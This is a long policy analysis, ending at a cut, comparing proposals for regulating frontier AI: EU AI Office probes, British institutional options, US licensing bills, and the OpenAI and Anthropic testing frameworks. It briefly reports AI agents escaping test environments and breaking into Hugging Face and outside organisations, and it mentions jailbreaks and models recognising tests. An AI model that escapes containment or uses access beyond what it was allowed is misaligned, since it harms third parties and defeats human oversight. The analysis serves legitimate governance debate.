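The summer's hacking incidents are a harder test for the AI Office. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). On October 9 the European Commission held a special meeting of the scientific panel to discuss loss of control and how well people can monitor new models.

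On November 6 the office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so a reporting duty does not help in those cases.

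The Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, it had taken no step beyond requesting information from either company, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

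The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that this puts them out of the Commission's reach. If so, the Commission could not use these rules to punish a developer whose unreleased model damaged a European company. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that reading prevails, the Commission's authority would extend to the internal work that outsiders know least about. The EU courts would probably have to decide.

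The office needs evidence that will hold up in court, so four months of questions do not prove that it is timid. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years".

### Britain's choice between an institute and a regulator

For years British governments told existing regulators to oversee how AI was used, but did not regulate the development of models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this policy from 2016. Under it, a medical regulator could act against an unsafe diagnostic tool, but nobody had similar authority over the laboratory that trained the underlying model.

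After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the British government began to doubt that its existing approach to AI was enough. In 2023 it founded the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute belongs to the government's technology department and tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no law that does so.

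One option is to set up an independent regulator and keep the institute as its scientific adviser. The institute would test models and report its findings, and the regulator would decide whether a developer had broken the law and what to do about it. Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI. Parliament would set broad aims, and the regulator would work out the details, which it could revise as models changed. But broad aims can leave developers unsure what they must do, as Ball complained about the American reviews, so the regulator would need to publish detailed guidance.

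Parliament could instead make the institute the regulator. The institute already has specialists and experience with unreleased models, and a new agency would have to compete with it for the same few people. The official who decided whether to stop a model could question the testers directly, without waiting for another organisation's report. Britain has expanded an existing body before. It first planned a new regulator for online harms, then gave the job to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

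But developers now share information with the institute partly because it cannot punish them. If a frank conversation could lead to a fine, they would send lawyers and disclose only what the law required. A legal right of access would make up for some of this, but officials cannot demand a document they do not know exists. The institute also does research with the companies, and might find it awkward to prosecute a partner. As a regulator, it would have to judge cases that rested on its own tests, and if one of those tests caused an accident, it would have to investigate itself. While it remains inside a government department, ministers could also influence its decisions.

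The case for separating the regulator from the institute is stronger, provided the regulator has its own right to information and enough technical staff to challenge the institute's advice. Without these, it would depend on a government department for its evidence and would not be independent in practice. The EU combined the two jobs in the AI Office, which can both evaluate a model and build the case against its developer, with outside experts to advise it.

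Either kind of British regulator would have less leverage than the AI Office. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets and America's direct influence over the industry. A developer that disliked a British order could leave the British market more easily than the EU's, though a threat to leave would be less convincing from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

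The British government has not settled the question. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced a Cabinet committee on the subject, according to the Prime Minister's Office. In September, a parliamentary committee had asked for an AI bill, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

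## A US licensing agency or commission

A developer can release a frontier model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office's approval, and in the United States unless an official steps in. Under a licensing agency, releasing one without prior permission would be illegal. Three American proposals from September 2026 often come up in this debate: Cass Sunstein's commission, a Senate bill that Majority Leader John Thune is negotiating, and the department that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create. Only the Sanders and Casar proposal clearly includes licences.

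### Proposals since 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licences. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that voluntary company efforts would not be enough. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a government authority to enforce the rules, possibly by licensing the training or release of models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in which an independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models.

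Later bills put more weight on testing. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. According to FedScoop, it would have written a take-home test for developers to check their own systems for extreme risks. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would have the Energy Department run an evaluation programme. Neither bill became law. Altman also changed position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

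### Sunstein's commission

In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (September 11, 2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called for a commission of five members, including a chair. Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, thinks a group deliberates better than a single leader and brings in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports, write binding rules and impose civil fines. Courts would review its rules and fines.

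In some cases the commission might have to consult the secretaries of defense and state and the head of the White House budget office. This would bring in knowledge of military and diplomatic risks, but the Pentagon, which buys AI models, would also have a chance to influence decisions about its suppliers. The commission might also have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, in classified and public versions. Ninety days is barely enough to hire staff, so the first report would probably rely on what CAISI and the developers already know.

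Sunstein suggests that the commission should generally weigh costs and benefits when it writes rules. For example, a month's delay that cost a developer and its customers $1 billion would be worthwhile if it removed more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If it removed only a 1-in-100,000 chance, the expected benefit would be $10 million. Nobody can currently measure the chance of an AI disaster that precisely, so the answer would depend heavily on the commission's assumptions.

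Sunstein would let the commission issue emergency orders to stop imminent or catastrophic threats. He leaves open whether it should issue licences and whether AI companies should pay for it. Without licences, the commission would work much like the Federal Trade Commission, which makes rules and punishes companies that break them.

### The Senate negotiations

Thune is negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, writing in Fortune, described Thune's plan as an office with the power to block a model's release (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). But a Reuters story on the talks, published in Ya Libnan, said the senators were considering new powers for the commerce secretary, whose department runs CAISI (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants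 to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The secretary could ask for proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test a company's products. The government could also block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). In mid-September, the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and had not published any text.

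A power to block is weaker than a licence requirement because, if the tests are inconclusive, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, while under the Senate plan it could release the model unless the government blocked it. If the government needed a judge's order to block a model, it would have to present its evidence before the block took effect. If the company instead had to sue after a block, its model would probably stay off the market during the case.

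*Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Thune wants a "light touch" but told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, which suggests he would not sign the bill. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, so a weak federal duty could leave the public with less protection than before.

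### The Sanders-Casar department

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An early summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance, and some press reports repeated this. The sponsors dropped that wording before introducing the bill.

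The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, defined as those trained on 10^25 or more operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at almost the same threshold, but there it only triggers extra duties. The American pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter (a developer licence) from the department, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

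The department would also license models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules that would require companies to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department. Individuals who broke the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

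The bill might outlaw models that companies already use, although news reports mostly presented it as a ban on future superintelligence plus a temporary pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to a separate ban on developing, funding, deploying or even possessing a system with any of six "precursor" traits. These include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors claim in their own press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that models can already automate research to build smarter AI.

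On that reading, a developer could break the law by keeping a model it had already trained. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so some models might return in a safer form. But it is hard to see how a developer could stop a model from speeding up AI research without also making it worse at ordinary programming. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, similarly asks whether a company would break a proposed ban on self-improving AI if it used a coding agent to improve its training software. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill on self-improvement for the new Congress, but it would need a clear answer to that question.

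| | Sunstein's commission | Senate negotiations | Sanders-Casar department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The commission | Congress sets a duty of care; details unsettled | The department, with expert advice |
| Who examines? | The commission's investigators | Government auditors | The department |
| Who pays? | Possibly AI companies | Normally taxpayers | Normally taxpayers |
| Who can stop a model? | The commission, by emergency order | The government, with a role for the courts | The department, by refusing approval |
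| Who reviews the regulator? | The courts | The courts | The courts |

### How a licence would work

Suppose a company plans to train a model using 4 × 10^25 operations. That is four times the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, so the company knows in advance that it needs a licence. It applies with a plan that describes the training, the security around the model's weights, the tests it will run and the results that would make it stop.

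The agency cannot know before training what the model will be able to do, so it would need to decide again before release. US nuclear regulation traditionally worked similarly, requiring one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. For the second decision, the developer would have the burden of proof. It would submit test results, records of anything that went wrong and evidence that its safeguards worked. Government testers would then try to get past those safeguards. But no test can show that a model lacks every dangerous ability, especially if the model can recognise tests, so the agency would have to state how much doubt it would accept.

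Approval could come with conditions. The agency might limit the first release to selected customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or require the developer to monitor use and report serious incidents. It could also restrict how employees use the model inside the company. A licence might last for a fixed period, with an earlier review if the developer made the model much more capable.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, already has rules for renewing and revoking licences. If a company applies for renewal in time, its licence for a continuing activity stays valid until the agency decides. This protects the company from a slow agency, but it could keep an outdated safety approval in force for months. Before revoking a licence, an agency normally has to give the company written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it. The agency can skip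 this step if the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action.

A developer could appeal to a court, which would check whether the agency had followed the law and whether the evidence supported its reasons. The court would usually send a flawed decision back to the agency rather than decide for itself whether the model was safe. In June, Anthropic complained that it had received no written details of the concern about Fable 5. A licensing law with published criteria would have given it a much clearer decision to challenge.

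### Licensing the developer or the model

To license a developer, the agency would assess its security, staff, testing methods and record of reporting problems. One licence could cover every model the company trains, including those that only employees use. It could also require the company to contain AI agents during tests. OpenAI's agents escaped during tests before they attacked Hugging Face, and a licence that applied only to public releases would not have covered those tests.

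The weakness of licensing developers is that a good company can still make a dangerous model. The agency might also hesitate to revoke a licence, because that could shut down services that millions of people use. It would need smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on new training runs.

Licensing each model gives the agency evidence about the specific product and lets it refuse one model without closing the company. But it also requires a definition of the product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model but different safeguards, so the agency would have to decide whether they needed one licence or two. It would also have to decide whether Anthropic needed a new licence when it added the classifier that blocked Amazon's jailbreak. If every change required approval, developers might delay useful security fixes.

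Requiring both a licence for the developer and approval for individual models, as Sanders and Casar propose, would cover more of the danger. The developer's licence could set rules for security and internal use, and only new models or large improvements would need separate approval. Publishing a model's weights should always need separate approval, because revoking the licence afterwards would not undo the release.

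### What *Trump v. Slaughter* decided

Sunstein wants the commission to be independent of the executive to reduce political pressure, but concedes that Congress probably cannot make it so because of *Trump v. Slaughter*. In that case, the Supreme Court voted six to three to overturn *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal. The earlier court had reasoned that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature and a court, so the president did not need full control over its members.

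Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that reasoning and classed the commission's work as executive power, which belongs to the president. The Congressional Research Service quotes the opinion's test: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." A commission that licensed Google, fined OpenAI or wrote rules for Anthropic would almost certainly meet that test.

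Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the decision upset more than a century of practice, going back to the first independent agency in 1887. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, wrote that the theory behind such agencies, that technical experts would run them neutrally, had come to look "quaint", according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*.

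The Court did not fully define executive power or decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialised bodies, such as the Tax Court, from dismissal. It also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under the head of an agency. If Congress can still protect some of them, an AI commission's chief scientist might be harder to dismiss than its commissioners. A body that only tested models and published the results might also fall outside the ruling, because it would not enforce anything against companies.

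Gadinis's claim that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House is therefore slightly overstated. But the open questions are of little help to an agency with stop power. An AI commission could hardly claim the Federal Reserve's exception either, because it would have no comparable history. The Court upheld that exception by only five to four in *Trump v. Cook*.

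Five members would still be better than one, because they could publish dissents and the Senate would have to confirm each of them. But the president could dismiss any member over a vote, so the others would know that dissenting might lead to their own dismissal. The ruling would not make the Sanders-Casar department less independent, because presidents could already dismiss cabinet secretaries at will.

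If a commission lacked a quorum, a licence requirement would stop every new model, whereas a commission with only the power to block models could not stop any. A president could therefore halt new models or free them from oversight by dismissing commissioners and not replacing them. Congress could reduce this risk by naming career officials to make temporary decisions, though the president might be able to dismiss them too.

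### A president's promise

As a fallback, Sunstein proposes that the president publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for good cause. He admits that nobody could enforce this promise but thinks it could still be important.

One precedent is the Justice Department's 1973 regulation promising not to remove Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor, except for "extraordinary improprieties". That October, Cox demanded recordings of President Nixon's conversations, and Nixon had him dismissed anyway. The attorney general resigned in protest, and public anger forced the administration to appoint a new prosecutor within two weeks. The promise did not save Cox's job, but it helped people see the dismissal as an abuse and kept the investigation going.

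An AI commissioner would have less protection than that. Few voters would notice a dismissal over one model's licence, and the president could cite poor performance as the reason. A president's promise would also not bind a successor. Trump seems unlikely to make such a promise, since he posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Congressional Research Service reports that he has dismissed dozens of officials who were supposed to be protected by statute.

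A promise is still worth having, because it has little downside and senators can cite it when they consider a replacement. But Congress should design the commission assuming the president will break the promise. Published criteria, written reasons and court review would not prevent the president from appointing a loyal commissioner, but they would limit what that commissioner could do for the White House.

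### Slow rules, scarce experts and barriers to entry

A federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, consider comments and defend the final version in court. This can take years, while frontier models change within months. The agency could put broad safety goals in its rules and technical details in each licence, which it could update separately. Sunstein's emergency orders would cover urgent cases.

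Setting up the agency also takes time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Sunstein cites as the most recent result of a major effort to design a new agency, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it. The Senate did not confirm a director until 2013. If the AI department took as long to become "fully staffed", the Sanders-Casar pause could last for years. Senators who wanted a longer pause could also refuse to confirm the department's leaders. A fixed deadline for interim rules would make the length of the pause more predictable.

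Lorica warns that government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. Licensing helps a little, because the developer has to produce the evidence and the agency only checks it. But the agency's staff must still be skilled enough to notice a weak test or a missing result. Fees from developers could pay for higher salaries, though the agency would then rely on the industry for its budget. Having Congress set the fee by law would be safer, because companies could not withhold money after a decision they disliked.

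Forkast reports that in September all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against AI-specific regulators and favour existing rules for each sector. That approach would leave the same gap as in Britain, where no sector regulator had authority over the companies that trained the models.

Licensing could also entrench the largest companies, as critics of safety rules fear. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, and a company that can pay to train a frontier model can probably afford an application. But computing power gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year. The Sanders-Casar charter would also apply to companies that only sell advanced AI, which might include small firms that resell access to another company's model. Congress could exempt resellers and let the agency raise the threshold after a public review.

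A president could also use the power to refuse a licence to get something else from a developer. An essay in Common Dreams argues that companies such as Anthropic should need a federal licence before they can sell shares to the public, with independent tests and an enforceable power to pause training. It adds that no administration should be able to use licensing to extract favours, such as unrestricted military access to models. Courts could overturn a refusal made on such grounds, but the case might take longer than the few months in which a new model earns most of its money, so many developers would probably give the administration what it wanted.

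## Mandatory testing, with and without a government veto

A law can make developers submit their models for testing without making them get permission for each release. OpenAI proposed such a law on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic proposed one on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5. Both companies want outsiders to test the most capable models, and want developers to publish the results and report serious incidents. Anthropic's plan would let the government block a model when a test finds a grave danger, while OpenAI's would leave that decision to the developer.

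### Why Anthropic wants more than disclosure

Anthropic used to support only transparency laws, which make developers publish their safety procedures and test results. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the important ones. The company had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei warns that with a fixed list of requirements, items that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list.

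Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough to justify binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. If a model failed its tests, the government could block or reverse its release.

The comparison with aircraft is a good argument for testing, but it does not establish what standard AI systems should have to meet. Aircraft regulators can base their standards on past accidents, and they leave much of the checking to manufacturers' own staff.

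### Who would face the tests

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, gives the details. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up that used 3 × 10^25 operations, earned $50 million and spent $400 million would be exempt, even if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. An agency would review the criteria every year, and the framework suggests adding a capability threshold as training becomes cheaper.

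The tests would cover four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 15 days.

Each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. Amodei would accept either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk. The developer could keep trade secrets out of the review but could not suppress criticism.

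### How the government could block a model

Under the framework's main option for enforcement, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards switched on.

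The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek to restrict a model already on the market. Developers that skipped evaluations or hid incidents would face civil penalties that rose with repeated violations and with their global revenue. The framework does not give a percentage, so it is hard to tell whether the penalties would be heavier than the EU's.

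Anthropic suggests three limits on this power, which legislators could combine. The first would require the agency to sue for any remedy. In an emergency it could act before suing, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The second would require the agency to base its case on one of the four violations rather than on its own assessment of the risk. The third would require it to treat equally capable models alike, with a fast appeal for any developer that felt singled out.

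The framework is more tentative than the essay. It presents the blocking power as one possible approach and would let legislators begin with something lighter. It also does not clearly require a developer to wait for the evaluator's review before releasing a model. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, so a model released in March could get its first outside review in June. If Congress wanted a test before release, as the aviation comparison implies, it would have to add a requirement to wait.

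### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give the main job to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. OpenAI does not propose a numerical threshold for which models would count as most capable.

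CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It would have classified computers and help from national security agencies, which know things about weapons and foreign hackers that private testers do not. The plan is much less detailed about how much access to the model a developer would have to give. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

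Private organisations would do the rest of the checking. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed the safety rules. Assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine what a release test can miss, including powerful models used internally and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

A developer that broke the transparency, reporting or safety rules would face "enforceable consequences", which the plan does not specify. It would also remain liable for severe harm. Federal agencies could use frontier models only if they had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. As written, this purchasing rule requires only that an evaluation took place, so a model that did badly could still qualify.

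| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Congress, with an agency updating the guidance | CAISI, working with developers |
| Who examines? | The developer and an independent evaluator, private or public | CAISI before release; private auditors and assessors at intervals |
| Who pays? | Developers, possibly through a common fund, or government | Taxpayers for CAISI; developers for annual audits |
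| Who can stop a model? | An agency, possibly only through a court | The developer |
| Who reviews the regulator? | The courts | The commerce secretary or another senior official |

### The argument for leaving the decision to developers

OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing a model in stages and improving it after seeing how people use it. It warns against giving CAISI too many duties before it can carry them out.

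Testing errors strengthen this argument. Suppose that 10 out of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags nine of them but also flags nine of the 90 safe ones. If the government blocked every flagged model, half of the blocked models would be safe. Their developers would lose sales, and users such as hospitals and programmers would have to wait for useful tools.

But wrongly blocking a safe model does less harm than wrongly approving a dangerous one. A developer can release a safe model a month late, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic or recall published weights. High error rates are therefore a good reason to keep blocks short and test again, but a weaker reason to deny the government the power to block.

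### What a finding can achieve by itself

Even without a veto, a bad evaluation could hurt a developer. A bank might refuse to buy a model that CAISI had found easy to misuse, and an injured customer could use the finding in court. Fatima Faisal Khan analyzes OpenAI's plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan accepts that publicity and liability could work for most of the plan, and sees legitimate value in not putting a government censor between a company and its customers.

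Khan considers the missing veto the weakest point in the design for catastrophic risks. A lawsuit does not undo a biological attack, and publishing a warning does not prevent a developer from releasing an AI system. Khan describes the evaluator as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Somebody else would have to act on its findings, and the developer, which is best placed to do so, loses the most money by delaying the release.

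The developer would also publish CAISI's findings. OpenAI's separate rules for transparency reports would let companies redact trade secrets and security details, and Khan objects that these categories could cover almost anything. If developers could redact CAISI's findings in the same way, customers and courts might never learn how serious the warning was. CAISI's director would report to a cabinet member, who might want to spare a favoured company embarrassment. Legally requiring CAISI to publish its own findings, except for details that would help attackers, would make it more independent of industry and the executive.

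The deadline is another weakness. If CAISI missed it for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI had 30 days for each evaluation and could complete only two in that time. If five developers submitted models in the same week, three could release theirs without a finished evaluation. A developer worried about its results would have a reason to submit when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a limited extension, which would let the government briefly delay a release without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

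OpenAI's plan might not prevent the government from stopping models. If a CAISI finding alarmed officials, they could use export controls, as they did in June. The developer would then face a veto without the published grounds and quick court review that Anthropic proposes.

### What a veto would need

A government that blocks a model has to be able to explain where it drew the line. Anthropic's framework follows California law in defining a catastrophe but does not define a "significant" risk of one, so one evaluator might set the limit at a 1-in-1,000 chance and another at 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's plan also leaves "severe risk" undefined, but a vague term does less damage in a published finding than in an order to take a product off the market.

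The four risks also differ in how well anyone can test for them. Testers can watch whether a model breaks into a practice network. They can check a model's instructions for making a biological weapon, but they cannot safely carry out the whole plan. Khan notes that loss of control and recursive self-improvement have no agreed measurement. Congress could give the agency a veto over cyber and biological dangers first and add the others as tests improved. The drawback is that, until then, the agency could not block a model over loss of control, which could do the most lasting harm.

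A veto also needs safeguards against political misuse, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress cannot rely on protecting the agency's head from dismissal. Anthropic's proposal for court enforcement is therefore especially useful, because even a director loyal to the president would have to persuade a judge.

The rule that the agency may not act on its own view of the risk may be too strict. Suppose government scientists found a way past a model's safeguards and concluded that attackers could use it to shut down a power grid. If the developer and its evaluator had both rated the risk acceptable, the agency could not block the model on that ground. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or biased, or lacked time or access. The veto in Anthropic's proposal would then depend on someone else acting, as the findings in OpenAI's proposal do.

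In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within three days of the release, and their report was not an independent evaluation. So under a strict reading of the framework, the government might have had no grounds to act, even if the flaw had been as serious as officials feared. It would be safer to let the agency issue a short emergency order on its own evidence and then make it justify the order in court.

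If Congress kept the strict rule, the choice of evaluator would be critical. Anthropic warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. The framework leaves these measures optional, but without them a developer could make the veto largely ineffective by hiring a friendly evaluator.

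Khan asks why private testers are necessary. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies they examined, and would have easier access to the classified evidence. Anthropic accepts that government evaluators could eventually replace private ones.

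Hiring experts would be difficult. A draft House bill implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects salaries to strain that budget more than computing power would. OpenAI's plan would speed up hiring but does not mention waiting periods between jobs or rules that keep staff away from cases involving their former employers.

### How the positions changed by December

OpenAI moved towards supporting stronger rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national requirements and for governments to set shared safety limits at which development should slow or stop (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Lehane still presented the June plan as the way to achieve this and did not ask for a government veto. Somebody would have to decide when a developer had reached a limit, and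 the June plan gives no public body the power to enforce that decision.

Anthropic later proposed a broader government veto. Its June framework concentrated on deployment, and it was unclear whether the government could stop work inside a company. Amodei (2026) outlined a law with the broader veto in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could also block internal training and use through a defined administrative process. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a more capable model to improve later ones.

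Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, suggests that they could push through a law even if the White House is unenthusiastic. Some want more than a veto. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who responded to Amodei by again calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

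### What the companies stand to gain

Strict rules could help Anthropic by slowing its competitors, and Anthropic would have to change relatively little because it already does much of what they require. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. This objection is a good reason to distrust voluntary pacing, but it does not count against a veto held by a public agency.

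Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, makes the sharper accusation that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its founders. The June framework partly answers this by requiring evaluators to certify their independence from AI developers, which could include disclosing their funding, shareholdings and past jobs. It is less clear whether an evaluator would have to turn down an assignment at OpenAI because one of the evaluator's donors had invested in Anthropic. Legislators could settle this by applying the conflict-of-interest rules to ties with a developer's competitors as well.

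Amodei has acknowledged the charges of hype and regulatory capture, and replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and part of its lead for safety. The company has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice in a fast-moving market. But InfoCom also reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting only 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The difference is understandable given the competition, but it also shows how little voluntary restraint can achieve.

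Anthropic's position on state law is harder to explain as self-interest. It opposes pre-emption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, a company that followed the federal rules could still be sued.

OpenAI's plan would let the company keep control of its release dates and would replace state laws on frontier risks with a single federal system. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws quickly, while CAISI would need years to develop its tests, leaving a period with neither. The purchasing ban might also steer government contracts towards a few established companies. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of OpenAI's earlier policy ideas but raised concerns about its executives' lobbying through Leading the Future, a political action committee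 that favours industry-friendly rules.

Lehane replies that the rules should cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories, not start-ups. He also argues that public standards would reduce the power of the leading companies, which now write their own rules. OpenAI has partly backed this up by endorsing four California bills, some of which it had lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. But no one can check the promise to start-ups until OpenAI or Congress proposes a threshold and decides who pays for the tests.

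Both companies could also gain influence over the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its measurements with developers, who would supply some of the data. Khan thinks this would give them more lasting influence than anything in the statute, because whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. CAISI cannot avoid asking developers for help, so Khan proposes that it publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over their content.

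## An industry-funded body under government supervision: the FINRA model

OpenAI's and Anthropic's June plans both need a federal agency that can hire scarce experts and resist political pressure. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that would do most of the work instead. The industry pays for the SRO, which writes and enforces rules for its members, and a government agency supervises it and can overrule it. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. On July 14, 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a similar body to test frontier models. Within days, news outlets reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

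### How FINRA works

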